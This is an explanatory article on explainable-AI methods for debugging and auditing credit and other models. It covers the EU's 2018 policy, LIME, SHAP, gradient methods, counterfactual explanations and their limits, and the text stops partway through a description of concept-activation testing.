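# Explainable AI for debugging and auditing AI systems, and the case for regulators to encourage it

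## What explanation methods are for, and what the Commission said in 2018

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that develops techniques, known as explanation methods, for making the outputs or inner workings of AI systems understandable to people. The name is fairly recent. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The aim is older, and MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had a large component for explaining its advice. Developers use explanation methods to look for faults in their own models, and auditors can use them to check models that other people built. Lawmakers, particularly in the European Union, have taken them up as a way to make AI systems more accountable.

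### One refusal and four sets of questions

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank enters her income, debts and repayment history into a model it trained on past borrowers' records, and the model estimates her chance of default. The estimate is above the bank's cut-off, so the bank turns her down.

The applicant wants to know which facts about her raised the estimate, and what she would have to change to get a loan next time. Staff of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England framed her questions similarly in the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019). They expected even a sophisticated borrower to prefer a short summary of her own case to a full account of a complicated model. But as Martens and colleagues point out, asking why the system denied her credit is different from asking why she is not creditworthy. A model can predict default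 well from a proxy, a fact that is correlated with default but doesn't cause it. A truthful explanation of the refusal would then have to include the proxy, but changing it might not improve her ability to repay.

For the developer, the refusal may be a symptom of a fault. Perhaps the input data was wrong, or perhaps the model does badly on a whole class of applicants, such as people with short credit histories. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2019) reports on interviews with around twenty data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. Most struggled to work out why a model performed poorly on certain inputs, and some hoped that explanations would help "narrow down where things are broken". Debugging means finding the cause of a fault in one's own model, then repairing and retesting the model.

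An auditor comes from outside the development team and checks the system against stated criteria. The auditor may still work for the bank. Bhatt and colleagues found that financial firms have their own risk and legal teams review every deployed model. The auditor asks whether the reasoning behind the refusal is sound, and may alter the applicant's figures slightly to see how much the estimate changes. An unexpectedly large change can indicate an unstable model.

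The regulator cares less about this applicant than about the thousands of others. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring*, argue that supervisors need to see the whole system, because a model can discriminate through proxies and combinations of variables that no single refusal letter will reveal. The regulator also wants evidence that someone at the bank is accountable for the model.

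Other papers divide the audiences differently. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) includes the human operator who oversees the system, and *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) includes the business owners who decide whether to adopt it. The audiences' needs differ under any of these divisions, and Bauer and colleagues conclude that no single format can meet them all.

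Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations about how they used explanations. The users were overwhelmingly engineers and data scientists who wanted to check a model before deployment, and seldom the people whose applications the model scored. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice. The interviews are also seven years old, so the balance may have shifted.

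### Why a trained model can be opaque to its makers

The developers of a machine-learned model choose a type of model and a training procedure, but they do not write the decision rule themselves. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit past cases. The developers can then inspect every parameter, but they often cannot use them to explain why the model produced a particular output.

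How hard the translation is depends on the type of model. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = a + b₁ × income + b₂ × debt + …

In a linear scoring model, anyone can read off how an extra £1,000 of debt changes the score, and the change is the same for every applicant. Jung and Bracke (2019), of the Bank of England and the FCA, compared a linear model with a more complex machine-learned one, using data on 6 million UK mortgages. The plot of interest rate against predicted default risk was a straight line for the linear model but scattered dots for the machine-learned one, where the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

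The two models had mostly the same main drivers, and the age of the mortgage ranked first in both. A list of the most important inputs would therefore have made them look alike, even though they worked very differently. The difference matters most under new conditions. One can estimate what the linear model would predict at an interest rate of 10%, which is beyond the plotted range, by extending its line. The complex model has no such line, and Jung and Bracke saw no way to know how it would behave at that rate without testing it.

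Neural networks are harder still. Deep networks can have more parameters than there are data points, and the parameters interact in non-linear ways, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Large language models have billions of parameters, and they pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The paper also cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or decision points at once. A bank could therefore document its model completely and accurately without helping the supervisor understand it.

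Secrecy is a separate problem from complexity. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties. An explanation method can help with complexity, but if a vendor refuses to share its files, the remedy is contracts or law.

### The vocabulary, and a dispute over two words

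A bank that wants to account for its decisions can use an interpretable-by-design model, one simple enough for a person to read and check the full calculation, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions). Alternatively, the bank can keep a complex model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes for the finished model. Martens and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that post hoc methods tackle the complexity of one algorithm by adding another.

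An explanation is local if it accounts for one output, such as the refusal of one applicant, and global if it describes the model's behaviour as a whole. Local explanations can be combined into a global one, as when Jung and Bracke built their overall ranking of drivers by averaging over thousands of individual cases.

A post hoc explanation is a second calculation, separate from the model's own, so it can be wrong about what the model computes. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects that computation. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender's explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. The applicant would probably find this believable and has no way to check it. Experts cannot easily check it either, because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, the field has no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or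 complete.

"Explainability" and "interpretability" are the most confusing of these terms, because two influential bodies define them in opposite ways. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the BIS use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings arrived at it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does the reverse in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its framework for managing AI risk. There, "explainability" refers to how a system made a decision, and "interpretability" to why it made the decision and what the output means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote.

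Practitioners lean towards the BIS usage. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 people took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its internals. The research literature is still divided, and *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) found that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably. The definition matters in practice because a bank ordered to ensure "explainability" might have to give its customer a reason under one definition and its supervisor an account of the model's inner workings under the other. From here on, explainability means how far people can account for a model's output, and interpretability means how far they can understand its inner workings.

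### The Communication of April 2018

The European Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (COM(2018) 237) on 25 April 2018. It is a Communication, a statement of policy without the force of law, and most of it deals with investment, skills and access to data. In section 3.3, on the ethical and legal framework, the Commission argued that people need to understand how AI works if they are to trust it, and that research into explainability therefore matters. To increase transparency and "minimise the risk of bias or error", it recommended that developers build AI systems in a way that "allows humans to understand (the basis of) their actions".

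The same section refers to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which took effect a month later. The GDPR gives people subject to solely automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Commission also promised to support research on explainable AI and to run a pilot project on "algorithmic awareness" that the European Parliament had proposed. It listed explainable AI, unsupervised machine learning, and energy and data efficiency among the research fields that its funding proposals for the 2021 to 2027 EU budget would cover. A footnote to that list repeats the sentence about bias and error almost word for word.

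The recommendation is loose. The Commission did not name a method, and its wording covers both models that people can read directly and post hoc explanations of models that they cannot. It did not specify which humans should understand, though the applicant and the developer need quite different things. It also imposed no duty on anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, observed in its *Policy Brief* that the Communication contained no new legislative proposal. Binding rules on AI came years later, with the EU AI Act. The Commission cited no evidence that understandable systems make fewer errors or show less bias, although a few pages later it complained that many debates about AI rested on "opinions, hearsay and assumptions".

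The pilot was meant to supply some of the missing evidence. The Commission hired the consultancy Optimity Advisors, with FPF as a partner, for a study whose aims included building a scientific evidence base on algorithmic decisions. The first public result, algo:aware's *State-of-the-Art Report*, came out in December 2018. It relied mainly on desk research, reviewing the academic debate and indexing policy initiatives, and did not test explanation methods. The report described explanation as one of several routes to transparency, alongside simpler models, published performance figures and human oversight. It left open which methods of transparency would actually promote effective oversight.

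### Three claims in one sentence

The Commission's reasoning contains at least three claims that researchers can test separately: that explanations make people trust AI systems, help them find errors, and help them find bias. To "minimise" the risk of error or bias, someone must also repair the faults that people find.

Explanations can affect trust and error-finding in opposite ways. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), an FCA research note, reports an online trial with 8,860 UK adults. Each participant had to accept or challenge an algorithm's decisions on five invented credit applications. Three of the decisions were wrong. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make errors, paid them for correct answers, and randomly assigned them to one of four explanations. The baseline listed all the data available to the algorithm. The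 second showed only the features the algorithm considered and their importance. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule to that combination.

| Outcome | Baseline: data available | Features and importance | Combination | Combination plus exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five cases | 82% | −3 points | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted wrong input data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
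| Spotted overreliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted failure to use a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Participants who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more confident but judged worse. The group that saw the exact rule did worst, so the problem was not that the explanations were unfaithful. In one case the algorithm had rejected an applicant with an income of £180,000 solely because of debt-collection accounts. Belton and colleagues suggest that a reader who sees the rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. The algorithm was a simple decision tree, and every group received some explanation, so the trial cannot show how people would do without one. The participants were also not developers with test data and time to investigate.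 The trial does show that higher confidence is not evidence that people are better at finding errors, and that the kind of error matters.

The claim about bias needs to be tested separately. The Commission noted that training data can bias AI outputs, but an explanation of one refusal doesn't show the applicant that data or how the model treats other people. Explanations can also be true but selective. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a rejected woman she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller request, but doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. To detect the bias, someone would have to compare decisions across groups of applicants, without relying on the lender to choose which explanations to show.

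## Crediting a decision to its inputs

The most common way to explain a refusal like the bank's is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The rejected applicant might learn that her low income added a lot to her estimated risk and her postcode added a little. LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produce such scores but calculate them differently.

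A toy model makes the differences visible. Suppose the bank estimates the chance of default from two facts: whether the applicant's income is low, and whether she lives in a postcode where many past borrowers defaulted. Both are true of her. The model's estimates are:

f(neither) = 0.2, f(income) = 0.5, f(postcode) = 0.3, f(both) = 0.8

Her estimate is 0.6 higher than that of someone with neither fact. Income alone adds 0.3 and postcode alone adds 0.1, so the remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present. The methods differ in how they treat that 0.2.

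### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates a complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Describe the case as a set of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random.
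3. Run the original model on each copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME finds the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the squared error between g and the original model f, weighted by π, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. LIME uses only the inputs and outputs of f, so it works with black-box access.

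The toy model has four combinations to query. Suppose LIME queries each of them equally often and cuts a copy's weight to a third for every fact that differs from the applicant's. The fitted line then gives income a score of 0.45 and postcode a score of 0.25. With equal weights the scores would be 0.40 and 0.20, and as the weights became more concentrated on her own case they would approach 0.50 and 0.30. These differences come entirely from how the analyst defines "near", since the bank's model stays the same.

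Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two drawbacks of their method. Removing patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because every patch is sepia. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the case being explained, no straight line will match it closely. The analyst can at least detect the second problem by measuring how well the line fits the altered copies.

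### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) replaces LIME's adjustable weights with a rule from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a group's winnings: average what each member adds over all the orders in which the members could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's inputs as the members and its output as the winnings. In the toy model there are only two orders:

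| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The scores add up to the full rise of 0.6, and the two inputs have split the joint 0.2 equally. For M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

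The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee justified the rule with three axioms. Local accuracy means the scores, added to a base value, equal the model's output. Missingness means an absent input scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score must not fall. They showed that among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME with its usual weights violates local accuracy or consistency. In the toy example, it violates local accuracy because its scores of 0.45 and 0.25 add up to 0.70, although the estimate rose by only 0.6.

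An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2ᴹ subsets of the inputs, which means 128 subsets for seven inputs and more than a million for twenty, so analysts usually approximate. Shapley sampling averages over a random selection of orders. Kernel SHAP runs LIME's regression with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to recover the Shapley values, and needs fewer queries than sampling for similar accuracy. Other versions use the structure of a particular type of model. Tree SHAP is for decision trees, Deep SHAP passes scores backwards through a neural network, and for a linear model with independent inputs, the score is the input's weight times its difference from its average.

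### Gradients and heatmaps

A model's gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. For an image classifier, an analyst can compute it for every pixel and colour the pixels accordingly to make a heatmap, often called a saliency map. Computing exact gradients normally takes access to the model's weights and internal calculations, known as white-box access, so an auditor who can only submit queries usually cannot use gradient-based methods.

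*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) summarises two weaknesses of plain gradients. They are noisy, which SmoothGrad reduces by averaging the gradients over many copies of the input with slight noise added. They also saturate. Once a model is almost certain, slightly changing part of the input barely changes the output, so the gradient is near zero even if that part was decisive.

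Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring along a route. The analyst picks a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the real input x. The score for input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Each input's score is its average gradient along the line from x′ to x, multiplied by how much that input changed. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen or a few hundred steps. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its output for x′.

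To apply this to the toy model, the inputs have to take values between 0 and 1. The formula 0.2 + 0.3 × income + 0.1 × postcode + 0.2 × income × postcode matches all four estimates. The methods then compare as follows:

| Method | Income | Postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, weights as above | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Shapley values | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at her case | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
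| Integrated gradients from "neither" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

All of these figures are correct. The gradient describes how a slight change to her case would affect the model's output, while the Shapley values divide up the whole difference between the output for her and the output for someone with neither fact. Integrated gradients matches the Shapley values here, but the two can differ on other models.

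Gradients can also be accurate but useless. The output of a decision tree changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) therefore treats gradients of such functions as uninformative.

### When inputs are correlated

SHAP's uniqueness theorem assumes that v(S), the model's output "when only the inputs in S are known", is already defined. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the analyst has to fill them in, and the theorem does not specify how.

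A second toy model calculates its estimate as 0.2 + 0.6 × income, where income is 1 for people on low incomes and 0 for everyone else. The bank collects postcodes, but the model ignores them. Half the population has a low income, and exactly those people live in the high-default postcodes. The average estimate is 0.5 and the applicant's is 0.8, so the difference to divide among the inputs is 0.3.

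One option is to break the correlation by drawing incomes from the whole population to find the output when only her postcode is known. The average output is still 0.5, so postcode gets 0 and income gets the full 0.3. The other option is to respect the correlation and draw incomes only from people who share her postcode. They all have low incomes, so the average output is 0.8. Postcode now adds 0.3 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, and the same is true of income, so each gets the average of 0.15.

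This example is rescaled from one in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). The paper argues for breaking the correlation, because explaining a calculation means working out what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP to respect the correlation, and broke it only as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was the right method, and warned other researchers against "improving" it.

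Whether an auditor should break the correlation or respect it depends on the question. Breaking it shows which inputs the calculation uses, which an auditor needs to know to check whether a bank feeds a forbidden fact into its decisions. Respecting it shows which facts about a person carry information about the model's output. An auditor would be badly wrong to read the 0 as proof that the bank treats all areas alike, since everyone in the high-default postcodes gets 0.8 and everyone else gets 0.2. It would also be wrong to read the 0.15 as proof that the model uses postcodes. If the concern is how different areas fare, comparing average estimates by postcode is simpler than either version of SHAP.

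Each option also has a practical drawback. Breaking the correlation means querying the model about low-income people in low-default postcodes, who do not exist in this population. A model may behave erratically on impossible inputs, and an uncooperative firm can exploit that behaviour to produce misleading explanations. Respecting the correlation keeps the inputs realistic but, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, it requires estimating how all the inputs depend on one another.

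*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which also counts an input's indirect effects through other inputs. It would credit postcode if living in an area lowers people's incomes, but not if people live there because their incomes are low. The analyst must know which of the two is true, and cannot learn this from the model.

### Dependence on the baseline

Each score in these examples is relative to a baseline, either the person with neither fact or the population average. Changing the baseline can reverse a score's sign. An income of £30,000 counts against an applicant when the average is £35,000 and in her favour when the average is £25,000, even though the model treats her identically in both cases.

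Images are harder, because no image is an obvious neutral baseline. With an all-black baseline, integrated gradients scales each pixel's score by its difference from black, so black pixels always score zero, even if the model recognised the object by its blackness. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tried three baselines on 500 photographs. On a measure of how well the heatmap picks out the pixels that matter, integrated gradients scored 0.16 with an all-zero image, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

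Testing baselines against each other doesn't fully settle which is best, because the test itself can depend on a baseline. A common test "deletes" the highest-scoring pixels by replacing them with other values, which are another baseline, and records how far the output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, integrated gradients is among the best methods if the test replaces pixels with zeros, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best if it replaces them with random noise.

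Defenders of baselines reply that this dependence is useful. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) suggests that choosing an explicit baseline can help because it makes the question explicit, though it warns against baselines that could never occur in reality, such as an average of very different states. Other researchers average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce dependence on any single one, but the analyst still chooses the population to draw from. The defence of explicit baselines is persuasive for loans, where a customer can understand and challenge a comparison with "the average approved applicant", but much weaker for photographs.

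### Instability under small changes

Two applicants with nearly identical finances and nearly identical estimates can receive quite different explanations. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning the function is made of flat pieces joined at creases. A tiny change in the input can cross a crease, and the gradient then jumps even though the output barely moves. LIME's explanations also vary because it draws its altered copies at random, so a second run can produce different scores for the same applicant.

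Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this sampling noise. Later assessments are less favourable, and their findings on SHAP conflict. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated LIME 1 out of 5 for stability and SHAP 4. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) measured the robustness of both on neural networks and found both unstable on a bank dataset and a home-equity credit dataset. Their scores there were below the paper's threshold of 0.5 and well below those of DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. Sovrano and colleagues assigned their ratings by judgement after reviewing the literature, so the 2025 measurements deserve more weight, at least for neural networks.

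One reasonable defence is that an explanation should change abruptly if the model does. Some of the stability measures described in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) allow for this. One divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output, so that an explanation method is not penalised for reflecting abrupt changes in that output.

Recent work also suggests that the damage depends on how people use the scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined what happens when developers group numerical inputs into bands, as a bank might with ages. The models' accuracy did not change. The sizes of the Kernel SHAP scores changed by up to 59 times the method's sampling noise, but the order of the inputs hardly changed and the top three stayed the same. The grouping would therefore not have changed a bank's list of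 the three main reasons for a refusal, but any share of the decision that the bank attributed to the applicant's age would have depended on how it grouped the data.

*RoSHAP* (2026) recommends treating each score as a random quantity. The analyst recalculates it on many resampled versions of the data and favours inputs that score high consistently. This takes longer than a single run, but the spread of scores shows which differences are too small to mean anything.

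### When methods disagree

Practitioners encounter these problems when explanation methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one method and against it according to another.

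Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on four datasets. One dataset covered criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of inputs tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on which large patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, were practically uncorrelated (0.001).

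Few practitioners had a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a separate survey, 14 people said they encountered such conflicts at work. Half relied on personal rules, such as a favourite algorithm, and about a third had no answer. Only two used a faithfulness metric. When Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input 7% of the time. Some justified their choice by how recent or mathematical the method's paper was.

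Metrics would not necessarily have helped them. He and colleagues give the example of a model that detects security flaws in computer code. Deleting the 20% of words that a saliency map or integrated gradients ranked highest cut the model's score by about 72%, while deleting a random 20% cut it by 88%. The model had not been trained on code with missing words, so the test partly measured its reaction to damaged input.

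Sarpong and Commey reply that the question of which method is correct is usually badly posed, because the methods compute different quantities. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report the assumptions behind their scores. The toy model supports their view, since each row in its table correctly computes a different quantity. But their reply helps only people who know which quantity they need. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows four explanations of one prediction that a patient has diabetes. The patient's body mass index counts against the diagnosis in the SHAP explanation and in favour of it in the LIME explanation. A doctor who sees only one of these charts has no reason to suspect the other exists.

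Naming the method is not enough either, because the same method can give conflicting explanations under different settings, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) discusses. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how a method fills in missing inputs and how it handles joint effects, and searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree, so that an analyst can tell where the choice of method is harmless. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it. Agreement produced this way is weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because the methods no longer agree independently.

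### The impossibility theorems

The strongest mathematical result against SHAP and integrated gradients concerns what people infer from the scores. It comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which covers methods that are both complete and linear, as these two are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on that input's function.

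Suppose a model's only input is income, its estimate for the applicant is 0.8, and the average is 0.5. Completeness then requires a score of 0.3 whether the model's curve is rising or falling at her income, so the score does not show whether earning slightly more would help her. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any score and any way a model might behave near the applicant as one input varies, there is a model with both. Therefore, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing, either on which direction to change an input or on whether the model responds to it at all.

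The theorem applies when the class of possible models is rich enough to contain these counterexamples, as the class of ordinary neural networks is, and the baseline includes cases outside the applicant's neighbourhood. It does not apply to linear models, which these methods describe correctly, or to plain gradients when the question is about a sufficiently small change.

The failure isn't confined to contrived cases, which matters because the guarantee is for the worst case and banks do not deploy models designed to defeat SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the scores with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was near chance.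 The tabular networks were small and the datasets old, so the results may not carry over to every credit model.

A better defence is that SHAP correctly divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs, and was never meant to predict the effect of changing them. This is true, but it means SHAP leaves out most of what matters to the applicant, who wants to know what to change.

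Correlated inputs create a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to the model, stable when the developer retrains it, and complete, meaning that it ranks every input. If two inputs are closely correlated and equally useful, the model may rely on the first after one training run and on the second after another, with no loss of accuracy. A faithful ranking must then change between runs, and a stable one must either be unfaithful to some of the retrained models or leave the two inputs unranked. In the paper's credit example, income ranks above the debt-to-income ratio in about half of the retrained models and below it in the other half. Caraker and colleagues found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

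Changing the type of model has a similar effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions, particularly when one was linear and the other tree-based.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order of the inputs is unstable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes a related remedy, scoring correlated inputs as a group. Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know what the data supports, but it is less suitable for a refusal letter, because one particular model turned the applicant down. If that model relied on her income, an explanation citing her income is correct, even though other retrained models might have relied on her debts.

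Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, rather than using attribution, to find out what would happen if an input changed. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in a group of ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%. The test would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and raise no false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the inputs do. That many queries would take about twelve seconds at the speed Ribeiro and colleagues reported for a random forest of 1,000 trees on a 2016 laptop. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the group, so the approach works for a handful of inputs but not for every pixel of a photograph.

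## Counterfactual cases, concepts and training examples

Someone who already has a change in mind can test it by querying the model directly. The rejected applicant may not have one and may want to know what change would have got her the loan. A developer may want to know whether the model has learned a pattern that no single input records, or which past borrowers led it to rate the applicant as risky. Feature attribution does not answer these questions, so researchers have developed other methods for them.

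### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving one to everybody affected by an automated decision. Its example is an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000.

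To find the explanation, a computer searches for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is an altered version of it, f is the model, y′ is the output she wants, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises altered cases that miss the desired output, and the search raises λ until the model's output for x′ is close enough to y′. The second term keeps x′ near x. The result is approximately the smallest change to her data that alters the decision.

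The distance has to put pounds of income and years of employment on one scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Using this distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

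Suppose a bank estimates the chance of default as 0.50 − 0.01 × income + 0.02 × debt, with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone at 0.25 or below. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000 gets 0.40. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, several changes would have got her the loan:

| Change | New estimate | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £45,000 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
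| Debt falls to £2,500 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Income rises to £35,000 and debt falls to £5,000 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

All three are true and equally close, so the bank can choose which to tell her. The tie depends on the other people in the data. If incomes varied more and their MAD were £12,000, raising her income would be the closest change, even though the model and her finances would be the same.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, which the search can produce by starting from different random points. DiCE, a widely used method, looks for a varied set in a single search. Sovrano and colleagues gave DiCE 5 out of 5 for naming only features that affect the output. They gave it 1 out of 5 for stability because its answers change from run to run, so an applicant who asks twice could receive different advice.

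Some counterfactuals propose changes the person cannot make. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a crude distance measure, the search proposed fractional values for race and grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. When they used the MAD distance and allowed only valid values for race, the results were realistic, but those for black students changed their race to white as well as raising their test score.

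Counterfactuals that change a student's race are useless as advice, but they are valuable to an auditor because they prove that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. A bank can make its advice practical by preventing the search from changing race or age, but this also removes the evidence. An applicant therefore needs a search limited to things she can change, while an auditor needs one that can vary protected characteristics.

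Race can affect a prediction even when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The white students' counterfactuals changed only their test scores, even though their predictions came from the same network. Comparing students reveals more. The network predicted worse results for a black student with a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28 than for a white student with an average of 2.7 and a score of 18.3. Wachter and colleagues themselves expected large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

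The search also treats features as independent. It may suggest that an applicant earn £15,000 more without accounting for how a move to a better-paid job would reset her years with her current employer, which the model may also count. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that reliable causal models are hard to build and that one use of counterfactuals is to help people spot mistakes in their records. If the bank recorded £30,000 when she earns £45,000, she can see what to dispute. This defence works well for correcting records but is weaker for advice about the future.

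For a photograph, the nearest image that gets a new label often differs from the original in ways too slight for a person to see, so it explains nothing. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals were not yet reliable explanations for images.

### Testing for a concept

A photograph reaches an image classifier as pixel values, and none of them stands for "striped" or "female". Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures whether a network's output is sensitive to such a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe how to test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras:

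1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Thirty of each concept were enough in one of their tests.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, the numbers that one of its internal layers produces for each photograph.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept's vector, v.
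4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the network's zebra score would rise if its activations moved slightly in that direction.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.

The calculation in step 4 is a gradient taken with respect to the activations instead of the pixels:

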